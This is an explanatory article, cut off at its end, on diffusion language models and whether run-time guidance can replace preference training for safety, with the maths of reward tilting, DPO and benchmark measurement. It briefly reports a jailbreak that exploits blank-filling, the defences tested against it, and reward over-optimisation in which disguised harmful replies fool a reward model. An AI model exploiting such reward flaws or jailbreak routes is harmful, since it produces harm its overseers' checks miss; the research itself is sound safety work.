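# Guidance and preference training as ways to make diffusion language models safe

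## How diffusion language models write, and how their safety is measured

A diffusion language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly refining a whole block of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of adding one token at a time. It starts with a block of blanks or random tokens and turns it into readable text over anywhere from a dozen to a thousand passes. The technique comes from image generators, which gradually turn visual static into a picture. Text versions with several billion parameters date from about 2025, and in June 2026 Google released one, DiffusionGemma, that anyone can download.

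Like other models that learn from web text, a diffusion language model can produce abuse or instructions for doing harm. Developers can reduce this risk in two broad ways. Preference training, like the simpler refusal training, changes the model's weights before generation to make harmless answers or refusals more likely. Guidance corrects the model's predictions during generation without changing the weights. Guidance is appealing for diffusion models because every pass yields new predictions for the whole block, so each pass is a chance to redirect the text. Whether guidance could replace preference training depends partly on how these models write and partly on how reliable researchers' safety metrics are.

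### Writing by denoising

Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which write from left to right. An autoregressive model splits the probability of a text of length $L$ into a chain,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}),$$

and draws each token given everything before it. A token, once written, stays. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, Google's announcement of its model, compare this to a typewriter, and text diffusion to a printing press that stamps a whole block. That works as a picture of the speed. It leaves out the odd part, which is that the press stamps the same page many times and the text gets clearer each time.

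Training such a model starts with a recipe for ruining text, known as the forward process. Let $t$ measure the noise, from 0 for clean text to 1 for pure noise, and let $\alpha_t$ be a number that falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises. In masked diffusion, each position independently keeps its token with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise becomes a blank (a special mask token). Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, write this as

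$$q(x_t \mid x_0) = \mathrm{Cat}\big(x_t;\ \alpha_t x_0 + (1-\alpha_t)\, m\big),$$

where $x_0$ is the clean token, $m$ is the blank and Cat is a probability distribution over the vocabulary plus the blank. With the simple schedule $\alpha_t = 1 - t$, a text at $t = 0.4$ has lost about 40% of its tokens.

The model's main network, the denoiser, takes a text with some tokens blanked out and outputs a probability distribution over the original token at every position. It can use context on both sides of a blank, which an autoregressive model can't. It is trained on real texts with a random share of tokens blanked out, and the loss measures its errors only on the blanks. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025) weights those errors by $1/t$, where $t$ is the probability of blanking out each token. This makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which autoregressive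 training minimises directly.

Generation runs the damage backwards. To move from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the sampler leaves every filled position as it is. It fills each blank with probability $(\alpha_s - \alpha_t)/(1 - \alpha_t)$, drawing the token from the denoiser's distribution for that position. Here is one possible run for a six-token sentence in three steps, with $\alpha_t = 1 - t$ and each word counting as one token:

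| Noise level | Chance that a blank fills | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|
| start, $t = 1$ | – | `_ _ _ _ _ _` |
| 1 to 2/3 | 1/3 | `_ flew _ _ _ yesterday` |
| 2/3 to 1/3 | 1/2 | `She flew to _ _ yesterday` |
| 1/3 to 0 | 1 | `She flew to Los Angeles yesterday` |

On the first pass, the denoiser receives six blanks, plus the prompt if there is one. The prompt's tokens stay fixed throughout. The denoiser's predictions are vague at first, and the positions to fill are chosen at random. By the third pass, the surrounding words have narrowed the predictions considerably.

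This run could also have gone wrong at the third pass. Suppose that, given "She flew to _ _ yesterday", the denoiser splits the fourth position evenly between "Los" and "New", and the fifth evenly between "Angeles" and "York". The sampler draws the two tokens independently, using only the text as it stood before the pass, so half the time it produces "Los York" or "New Angeles". *DiLaDiff*, a 2026 paper on faster sampling, attributes the disappointing results of parallel generation to this mismatch between independent draws and the heavily correlated words of natural language. The remedy is to fill fewer blanks per pass. With a fourth pass, the sampler could have filled in "Los" first, and the denoiser would have seen it before predicting the next word. Filling one token per pass removes the conflict, but it also removes most of the speed gained from parallel generation.

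LLaDA, a model introduced by Nie and colleagues, relies less on chance to choose which blanks to fill. Its denoiser proposes a token for every blank, and the sampler keeps the proposals with the highest probability and discards the rest. Nie and colleagues call this low-confidence remasking, which is slightly confusing because the discarded proposals were never part of the text. In the stricter sense, remasking means blanking positions that already hold a token so that the model fills them again. Some safety methods rely on this stricter kind.

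### Tokens that stay and tokens that change

Without remasking, a masked model that has written "She flew to New Angeles yesterday" cannot correct it. Uniform-state diffusion avoids this problem by using no masks. Its forward process keeps a token with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise replaces it with one drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so generation starts from random tokens. At each reverse step, the sampler draws the token at every position from roughly a mixture of the current token, the denoiser's prediction and a small share spread over the vocabulary. Any token can change at any step, so "New" can still become "Los" on the next one, and *IDLM* (2026) notes that the same position can change several times.

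This flexibility makes denoising harder. Random words aren't marked as noise the way blanks are, so the denoiser also has to infer which tokens to replace. That is probably part of why uniform-state models long did worse than masked ones on language-modelling tests. In *The Diffusion Duality*, Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues (2025) narrowed the gap with a model called Duo, and cut its sampling from 1,024 passes to 8 with little loss of quality. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* that repeated editing makes uniform-state models easier to guide.

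Both variants work on a block of fixed length. To write something longer, a model can finish one block, freeze it and use it as context for the next. This is optional in LLaDA, but DiffusionGemma always does it, in blocks of 256 tokens. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. On each pass, the sampler ranks the 256 positions by entropy, a measure of how spread out the denoiser's prediction is. It accepts tokens in order, starting with the most certain, until their total entropy reaches a small limit, and puts new random tokens everywhere else. Given the even splits in the example above, this rule would accept either "Los" or "Angeles" and leave the other for a later pass.

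The sampler stops when the average entropy is close to zero and two passes in a row give the same most likely text, or after 48 passes. In Google DeepMind's evaluations, a block took about 12 passes, or roughly 20 tokens per pass, and the model wrote about 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google's documentation gives 12 to 16 passes as typical. The speed advantage is largest for a single user on a local machine and shrinks on busy servers, where autoregressive models can process many requests together. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag also rate DiffusionGemma's output quality below that of the standard Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which Google made it. A guidance method used for safety has about a dozen passes to revise the current 256-token block, and it can't change earlier blocks.

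### The models in the safety experiments

Almost all the evidence on guidance and preference training comes from a handful of models.

| Model | First published | Noise | Parameters | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | June 2024 | masked | about 110 million in one version | continues text; no instruction training |
| UDLM | December 2024 | uniform-state | well under 1 billion | research model |
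| LLaDA-8B | February 2025 | masked | 8 billion | Base and Instruct versions |
| Dream-7B | April 2025 | masked | 7 billion | Base and Instruct versions |
| LLaDA-1.5 | May 2025 | masked | 8 billion | LLaDA after preference training |
| Duo | June 2025 | uniform-state | well under 1 billion | research model |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | uniform-state | 25.2 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token | accepts images and video as well as text |

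A Base model has only learned to continue text, while an Instruct model has also been trained on pairs of instructions and answers. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, then on 4.5 million such pairs, and stopped there, without reinforcement learning. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added preference training in *LLaDA 1.5*. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) reduced the training needed for *Dream 7B* by starting from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and continuing training on 580 billion tokens.

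All seven have open weights, so anyone may download, run and alter them. DiffusionGemma's Apache 2.0 licence also allows commercial use. Some other diffusion models, such as Google's earlier Gemini Diffusion and Inception Labs' Mercury, run only on their owners' servers, so outsiders cannot retrain them or correct their predictions during generation.

Newer models are more capable than most of the models on this list. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled masked diffusion to 100 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA that outperforms both LLaDA and Dream on average. Safety results for the older models may not apply to the newer ones.

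### Prompts and judges

Most safety experiments on these models take one of two forms. In a continuation test, researchers give a Base model the opening of an unpleasant text and count how often its continuation is also unpleasant. In an adversarial test, they give an Instruct model a harmful request, usually disguised to get past its training (a jailbreak).

RealToxicityPrompts supplies most of the continuation tests. It consists of sentence openings from web text, each with a toxicity score from an automatic classifier. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) treats openings that score at least 0.8 as malicious and those below 0.2 as benign. BeaverTails, a collection of instructions and responses with safety labels, serves the same purpose. HarmBench lists harmful behaviours an attacker might request, and WildJailbreak collects harmful requests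 in adversarial wording. XSTest checks for needless refusals, using 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and a set of unsafe questions for contrast.

These sets measure different things. A model that completes a rude sentence with more rudeness has not necessarily helped anyone do harm. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) limited output to 32 tokens in its continuation tests on LLaDA and Dream, which is too few for usable instructions of any real length. A fixed list of prompts also doesn't adapt to a defence as a determined attacker would.

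Another language model, called the judge, labels the thousands of outputs in place of a human reader, and the results depend heavily on which model is used. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier from Meta, marks each response safe or unsafe under a list of hazard categories, and the unsafe rate is the share it marks unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts whose responses a judge labels harmful. The usual judge for this is the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether a response completes a harmful behaviour. Usage varies, however, and Yusuf, Jiang and Park use the heading "ASR" for a column that reports Llama-Guard's unsafe rate on ordinary toxic openings. WildGuard, another judge, labels refusals as well as harm.

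Yusuf, Shin and colleagues ran two of these judges on the same outputs from Dream's Instruct version, which they attacked with prompts that exploit the way diffusion models fill blanks. Without any defence, the HarmBench classifier labelled 82.0% of responses harmful and Llama-Guard labelled 80.7% unsafe. When they added DiffuGuard, a defence that blanks and rewrites suspicious passages, the HarmBench figure fell to 33.3% but the Llama-Guard figure rose to 84.0%.

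The defence either removed more than half of the harm or had no effect, depending on the judge. The outputs also became much less fluent. Plausibly, hazardous words in garbled text still trigger Llama-Guard, while the other judge no longer counts such text as a completed harmful behaviour. Both judges also scored complete responses, which in this attack include text that the attacker supplied. Yusuf, Jiang and Park warn that automatic judges may be sensitive to the style of an output, and list human evaluation as future work.

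Small samples also make safety measurements less precise. The adversarial tests in *The Tokens Strike Back* use 100 HarmBench behaviours. At a success rate near 50%, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about five percentage points, which repeating the run with new random seeds does not reduce. Differences of two or three points between methods therefore deserve little weight.

### Refusals, quality and cost

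A model can reach an unsafe rate of zero by refusing everything, so researchers also report a refusal rate. Yusuf, Jiang and Park compute it by searching the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This method takes little compute but is crude. It misses refusals that use other wording, and it counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal. Their list of opening phrases also includes "Hello!", so a response that begins with that greeting counts as a refusal too. On XSTest, where every refusal of a harmless question is a mistake (over-refusal), Yusuf, Shin and colleagues use WildGuard's labels instead. These labels don't depend on exact phrases, though a response that isn't a refusal may still be useless.

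Perplexity stands in for fluency. A separate autoregressive model, usually some version of GPT-2, reads the output $y$ and scores how predictable it is:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})\Big).$$

Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable, not that it is true or helpful, and repetitive text can score very well. Papers that introduce new models also use "perplexity" for how well the model itself predicts human text; for diffusion models, that figure is only an upper bound. Yusuf, Jiang and Park use a pseudo-perplexity for LLaDA, which masks one position at a time and has LLaDA predict it from the text on both sides. Those values are near 1 and can't be compared with GPT-2's.

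The choice of which outputs to score also matters. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues tested a method that steers the hidden states of LLaDA's Base version. On benign prompts, perplexity rose only from 17.5 to 21.6. On the toxic prompts, where the method was meant to act, it rose from 21.1 to 225, so reporting benign perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of the damage.

BERTScore compares an output with a reference text, normally the real continuation of a benign prompt. An encoder network turns every token of both texts into a vector, and the score averages the similarity between each token and its closest match in the other text. Unlike simple word overlap, it gives credit for paraphrase. It also changes very little. With the settings for the BeaverTails test, the same steering method raised benign perplexity from 17.5 to 943, a level at which the text is close to noise, but lowered BERTScore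 (out of 100) only from 84.65 to 82.61. An essentially unchanged BERTScore is therefore weak evidence that quality has survived. Scores also can't be compared across papers, since they depend on the encoder.

Papers usually measure computation in generator evaluations, the number of times the language model runs to produce one answer. An answer written in 32 denoising steps takes 32 evaluations, so writing eight candidates and keeping the safest takes 256. The count leaves out other computation, including any reward model that scores the candidates and any arithmetic that guidance adds at each step. That arithmetic can slow generation noticeably. When Yusuf, Jiang and Park applied their guidance to 192 of LLaDA's 256 steps, output fell 37%, from 0.382 to 0.241 sequences per second, with no extra runs of the model.

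## The argument that guidance could replace preference training

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and developers must repeat it whenever their safety requirements change. Yusuf, Jiang and Park add that people increasingly share models as frozen checkpoints, finished sets of weights that users run as they are. With guidance, an operator can introduce a new rule without retraining by replacing the classifier or the list of texts to avoid, and the rule applies from the next answer on.

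A short piece of algebra shows that, under the standard definition of preference training, a perfectly trained model and a perfectly guided one give every answer the same probability. This is a better reason to take guidance seriously as a substitute than its convenience, which wouldn't be enough on its own.

### One target for both methods

Developers usually start preference training by fitting a reward model, a network that scores texts, to people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then adjust the language model to earn high scores. A model that perfectly maximized the score alone would produce its highest-scoring text over and over. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would cause it. Developers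 therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Fix a prompt. Let $p(x)$ be the base model's probability of answering with text $x$, $r(x)$ the reward, and $q$ any other distribution over answers. The objective is

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - a\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when $q$ and $p$ agree and positive otherwise, and $a > 0$ sets the price of departing from $p$. Putting both terms under one sum, with $Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/a}$, gives

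$$J(q) = a \log Z - a\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/a}}{Z}.$$

Only the last divergence depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p^*$. So the best model is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is called the reward-tilted distribution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces this result to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s.

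Korbak and colleagues describe training and guidance as two ways of approximating $p^*$. Training changes the weights so that the model's outputs come close to $p^*$. Guidance leaves the weights of $p$ unchanged and samples approximately from $p^*$ at run time.

Suppose a base model answers some prompt in one of three ways:

| | Helpful reply | Refusal | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | −2 |
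| Base model | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Tilted, $a = 1$ | 0.810 | 0.135 | 0.055 |
| Tilted, $a = 0.5$ | 0.850 | 0.142 | 0.008 |

At $a = 1$ the harmful reply's weight falls from 0.3 to $0.3 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.041$. The three weights add up to 0.741, and dividing each by that total gives the third row.

The harmful probability shrinks as $a$ falls, but with a finite penalty it never reaches zero. Removing what remains would lower the objective, because it adds too much divergence. At $a = 1$, a model that never gives the harmful reply and otherwise keeps its proportions scores −0.357, against −0.300 for $p^*$. A developer who wants exactly zero needs a different target, which replaces the exponential with a factor of 0 for forbidden texts and 1 for all others. Yusuf, Jiang and Park aim their guidance at a target of this kind, the model's training distribution restricted to safe texts.

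The ratio of helpful replies to refusals also stays at six to one throughout, because the reward only punishes harm and gives both a score of 0. A model that refused everything would therefore earn the same reward as one that always helped. In this example, only the KL penalty keeps the model useful.

Guidance can sample from the target distribution $p^*$ exactly if it can wait until answers are finished before judging them. It keeps every helpful reply and refusal, keeps a harmful reply with probability $e^{-2}$, and otherwise starts again. The answers it keeps follow $p^*$, and getting one takes 1.35 attempts on average. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the computation this method needs grows with the largest ratio between an answer's tilted and original probabilities. That ratio is often modest for a bounded safety penalty, but it can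 be extremely large for long texts and rewards that few answers satisfy.

The tilt multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{-2/a}$ whatever those odds were, so the result still depends on the base model. If an adversarial prompt raises the base model's harmful probability to 0.99, samples from the tilted distribution at $a = 1$ are still harmful 93% of the time. Perfect training on the same objective would give the same rate.

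### Steering a half-written text

To use the intermediate passes of a diffusion model, guidance has to know which partial texts to favour. The quantity it needs is the soft value function,

$$v(x_t) = a \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/a} \mid x_t\big],$$

where the average runs over all the ways in which the unguided model might finish the partial text $x_t$. For a finished text, the value is simply the reward. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, give the exact guided step from $x_t$ to a slightly cleaner text $x_s$:

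$$p^*(x_s \mid x_t) = p(x_s \mid x_t)\,\frac{e^{v(x_s)/a}}{e^{v(x_t)/a}}.$$

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, because averaging $e^{v(x_s)/a}$ over the possible next steps gives $e^{v(x_t)/a}$. When we multiply the step probabilities of a whole run, every intermediate term appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these terms cancel. The product is the base model's probability of the run, times $e^{r(x_0)/a}$, divided by a factor for the starting point. In masked diffusion every run starts from the same block of blanks, so that factor is always $Z$. Adding up all the runs that end in the same text then gives exactly $p^*$.

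In the three-reply example, suppose the first pass produces partial text A or partial text B, each with probability 0.5. Without guidance, the model completes A with a helpful reply 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. It completes B with a helpful reply 30% of the time, a refusal 10% and a harmful reply 60%. At $a = 1$, $e^{v(A)} = 1$ and $e^{v(B)} = 0.4 + 0.6\,e^{-2} = 0.481$, so exact guidance picks B with probability 0.325 instead of 0.5. If it picks B, the second step reduces the chance of harm from 0.6 to 0.169. The overall chance of harm is the product of 0.325 and 0.169, which is 0.055, as in the table.

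This calculation is impossible for real texts, because nobody can average over every possible ending. The number of possible next steps is also a problem. The base sampler draws each blank independently, but the value depends on the whole text. For example, "kill" is harmless next to "process" and less so next to a person's name. Filling 20 blanks from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives $50{,}000^{20}$ combinations to weigh. Uehara and colleagues note that changing one token at a time reduces the count to the vocabulary size times the text length, which may still be a lot of values to estimate.

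### What an early error does

Practical methods replace the soft value with something easier to compute. According to *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025), most of them use the average reward instead of the average exponentiated reward, then estimate that average by scoring the denoiser's single best guess at the finished output.

The first shortcut is pessimistic when the outcome is uncertain. For B it gives −1.2 where the true value is −0.73, so guidance would pick B only 23% of the time. The second shortcut is more worrying. Jain and colleagues tested one-step guesses on a toy diffusion model of points in a plane and found them accurate near the end of generation but "essentially random" near the start. This result may not carry over fully to text, because a prompt gives the denoiser some information from the first pass, but a block of blanks still allows many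 possible completions.

If the estimate doesn't reflect the danger in B and is the same for A and B, B keeps its probability of 0.5, and the harmful reply comes out 8.4% of the time instead of 5.5%, even with a flawless second step. The result would be worse if the first step had left only harmful endings open. A masked model normally can't change tokens it has already filled in, so the second step couldn't have avoided a harmful reply.

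Small errors can also add up. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which texts consist of the letters a, b and c. The target forbids c and treats a and b equally. The value estimates are correct except that they slightly overrate any partial text ending in a. Over a text of length $H$, the output's distance from the target grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$, until the two have little in common. The forbidden letter never appears, so this error distorts the text without making it unsafe. In their second example, the estimate is correct but one token late. It is never off by more than a factor of two, but the guided output is identical to the base model's.

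Stronger guidance seems to need better estimates. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, prove an upper bound on the gap between the guided output and its target. With rewards spanning a range $R$, $T$ denoising steps and a typical value error of $\varepsilon$, the bound for ordinary reward guidance is

$$\frac{e^{R/a}}{2a}\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon.$$

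With $R = 2$, as in the example, reducing $a$ from 1 to 0.5 makes the bound about 15 times larger. The bound is a worst case for continuous diffusion models of the kind that make images, and actual errors may be much smaller.

One remedy is to let the sampler erase tokens at random moments, guided by the same imperfect values. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from growing with length for a broad class of mistakes. Their proof concerns autoregressive models, but remasking gives diffusion models a natural way to do something similar. Another remedy is to keep many drafts and copy the promising ones. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) shows that this makes accurate sampling computationally feasible if the estimates are nearly consistent from one step to the next, whereas uncorrected guidance of a single draft can't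 become arbitrarily accurate unless the values are perfect.

### Five premises

The algebra by itself doesn't show that guidance could replace preference training. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Guidance and preference training aim at the same distribution.
2. A classifier or reward model can judge harm from half-written text, early enough to change the outcome.
3. Guidance holds up when the prompt comes from an attacker.
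4. Guidance costs little in quality and computation.
5. Guidance stays in place after the developer releases the model.

Permanence, early detection, robustness and cost are empirical questions, and permanence matters mainly for models with open weights. The claim that guidance and preference training have the same target depends more on definitions, and can be tested against theory and general experiments on reward optimisation.

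### How far the targets coincide

The equivalence holds only if guidance and preference training use the same base model, reward and $a$. Within those limits it is quite general. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which skips the separate reward model) and picking the best of several samples all trade reward against divergence from the base model. For diffusion models over discrete tokens, *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) formally links reward training to classifier guidance, though its experiments are on DNA and proteins.

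The equivalence does not cover refusal training, which has no reward. It imitates examples, so its target is whatever answers the developers put in the training set. In the three-reply example, it could turn nearly all of the harmful 0.3 into refusals, whereas the tilt divides that probability six to one between helpful replies and refusals. Guidance could produce the same effect only with a reward that favours refusing harmful requests. LLaDA's Instruct version had no preference training, so an experiment that compares guidance with it provides little evidence about how guidance compares with RLHF.

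Preference training also misses its target in practice. *DISA* (2026) points out that PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, never use the tilted distribution as an explicit target, and instead increase the reward in small, limited steps. In *MaD-RL*'s (2026) experiments, GRPO concentrated probability on a single type of output. This is partly because the objective's divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$, heavily penalises a model for producing answers that are rare under $p^*$ but hardly penalises it for dropping good answers that $p^*$ includes.

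*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reverses the divergence so that the model has to cover all of $p^*$. Diffusion models trained this way scored up to 39.6 percentage points higher on reasoning tests than models trained with earlier reinforcement learning methods, so failing to match the tilted distribution can lower reasoning scores. The same failure could help or hurt safety. A model that settles on its most common good answer may stop producing the last 5.5% of harmful replies while losing some variety, or it may refuse everything.

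Guidance can also miss its target distribution. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues strengthened an earlier guidance rule at positions that looked unsafe and found that the modified predictions were no longer guaranteed to match any fixed target distribution. They had to derive new targets that the method does fit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) adds an explicit limit on harm to the objective and chooses the penalty from a small calibration set. When used to choose among finished answers, this method came close to models fine-tuned on preferences, but applying it to guidance at each token is a heuristic with no exact guarantee.

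*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) observes that training diffusion models with reinforcement learning requires estimates of the same soft value function that guidance uses, and that the usual way of getting them is unstable in both cases. But training can average its errors over many examples before anyone uses the model, while guidance has to get each answer right with the computation available at the time.

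So the first premise holds for idealised RLHF and idealised guidance, but that is no reason to expect a particular trained model and a particular guided one to behave alike.

### When the reward is wrong

A shared target also means shared mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the harmful replies, 0.03 of all answers, use wording that fools the reward model. The next table gives the total probability of harm under three versions of the reward:

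| Tilt | All harm scores −2 | Disguised harm scores 0 | Disguised harm scores +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| $a = 1$ | 0.055 | 0.087 | 0.144 |
| $a = 0.5$ | 0.008 | 0.048 | 0.245 |
| $a = 0.25$ | 0.0001 | 0.041 | 0.701 |

If the reward model merely fails to detect the disguised replies, harm levels off at about 4%. If it scores them above honest answers, perhaps because they are long and polite, a mild tilt halves the harm but a strong tilt more than doubles it. This is reward over-optimisation, where raising the measured reward past some point lowers the true reward. Every figure in the table applies to both perfect training and perfect guidance.

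Experiments show that optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can make outputs worse, whether the optimisation happens during training or at sampling time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its labels. As optimisation against a proxy increased, the gold score rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with choosing the best of $n$ samples. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given divergence from the initial model, so the penalty does not make up for a bad reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for DPO and related methods, even though they train no separate reward model.

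The amount of preference data limits what either approach can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as having independent, normally distributed quality. They prove that the improvement over the base model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2\rho M)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, $K$ the allowed divergence from the base model, $M$ the number of human comparisons and $\rho$ the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds however one uses the comparisons. In their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted form explained 97–99% of the variation, both for best-of-$n$ selection and for tilting. The logarithm makes progress slow. With $\rho = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%, and any divergence beyond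 that limit brings more risk than benefit.

Samples with a good average reward can also include rare disasters, which matter more in safety than in most uses of a reward. On a synthetic test with occasional extreme costs, Liang and Yu found that ordinary guidance reduced the share of high-cost samples from 19.4% to 1.95%. When they changed the objective to penalise the worst outcomes more heavily, they observed no high-cost samples. Other researchers have trained similar objectives into the weights, so this advantage isn't specific to guidance either.

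Guidance does have the advantage that an operator can correct its strength afterwards without retraining. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of run-time methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as the strength increases, which makes the best setting easy to search for. The search needs some answers with trustworthy scores, however, because an operator who has only the flawed reward model would see the measured reward keep rising.

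## Preference and refusal training in diffusion language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rests on a rearrangement of the reward-tilted distribution. If a model matches that distribution, the reward of an answer $y$ equals $a \log (p^*(y)/p(y))$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so a developer can skip the reward model and train on pairs of answers directly. Let $y^+$ be the preferred answer to a prompt, $y^-$ the rejected one, $p$ the starting model and $q$ the model in training. DPO minimises

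$$-\log \sigma\Big(a\log\frac{q(y^+)}{p(y^+)} - a\log\frac{q(y^-)}{p(y^-)}\Big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The constant cancels in the subtraction. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, relative to where it started.

The formula needs four log-probabilities, each for a complete answer. An autoregressive model computes each one exactly in a single pass by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens. A diffusion model cannot do this, so developers could not simply reuse the standard method.

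### Bounding the probability of an answer

A masked diffusion model can reach the same answer by many routes. Even at one token per pass, it could fill in a 100-token answer in about $10^{158}$ different orders, and the answer's probability is an average over all of them. Nobody can compute that. What researchers can estimate is a lower bound, which is LLaDA's training loss with the sign reversed:

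$$B_q(y) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{blank}} \log q(y^i \mid y_t)\Big] \le \log q(y).$$

Researchers average several draws, each using a random noise level $t$, one random masking of the answer and one run of the denoiser.

The estimates are very noisy. In the earlier example, "She flew to _ _ yesterday", "Los Angeles" and "New York" are equally likely, and here the two missing words are treated as the whole answer. At one token per pass, "Los Angeles" has probability 0.5, because whichever word is filled in first has probability 0.5 and determines the other. Its log-probability is −0.69, which the bound equals exactly in this case, but no single draw comes close to that value. Two-thirds of draws leave at least one of the words visible and score 0. The remaining third blank out both words and score −1.39 or lower, such as −2.77 at $t = 0.5$.

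The bound is exact in this example because both orders give "Los Angeles" the same probability. When the orders disagree, the bound falls below the true value. *LLaDA 1.5* argues that this gap is negligible for a well-trained model and that the shape of the DPO loss helps cancel the rest. The difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the true difference, so the argument relies on the gaps being small or similar. The paper treats the sampling noise as the main obstacle.

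### Reducing the noise

With bounds in place of log-probabilities, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes a preference score built from four noisy estimates:

$$s = a\big[B_q(y^+) - B_p(y^+)\big] - a\big[B_q(y^-) - B_p(y^-)\big].$$

Errors in the score don't average out in the loss, because $\log\sigma$ is curved. Suppose the true score of a pair is 2, so the model already favours the right answer, but the estimate is 6 half the time and −2 the other half. The average loss is then 1.06 instead of 0.13. That is higher than the loss when the model has no preference (0.69), so training would keep adjusting the model on a pair that needs little more training. *LLaDA 1.5* proves that the noise adds a bias no larger than the typical error of the score, and that the extra variance in the loss is at most proportional to the score's variance. Reducing the score's variance therefore limits both the bias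 and the extra variance in the loss.

The resulting method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), does this in three ways. It uses more samples for each bound, eight by default. It spreads them over different noise levels, with one random masking at each. It also uses the same noise levels and maskings for the model being trained and the starting model, so that much of the error cancels when one bound is subtracted from the other. The paper calls this antithetic sampling, although it is closer to what statisticians call common random numbers.

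The next table shows five of the training runs. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard scores answers to difficult chat requests.

| Noise levels × maskings | Shared draws | Variance of the score | GSM8K | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 14.3 |
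| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 15.6 |

Without shared draws, the variance is about a thousand times larger, yet GSM8K drops by less than a point and Arena-Hard improves. The run without shared draws also beats the single-sample run on eight of the nine benchmarks, despite having 50 times its variance. The variance of the score therefore doesn't fully explain the benchmark results. The paper suggests that independent draws expose the model to more varied data, but it doesn't test this.

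Preference training with eight samples takes about eight times as much compute as with one, but still less than 0.5% of the compute used for LLaDA's original training. The same technique applies to reinforcement learning, where the KL penalty contains a similar difference between two log-probabilities.

### What LLaDA 1.5 learned

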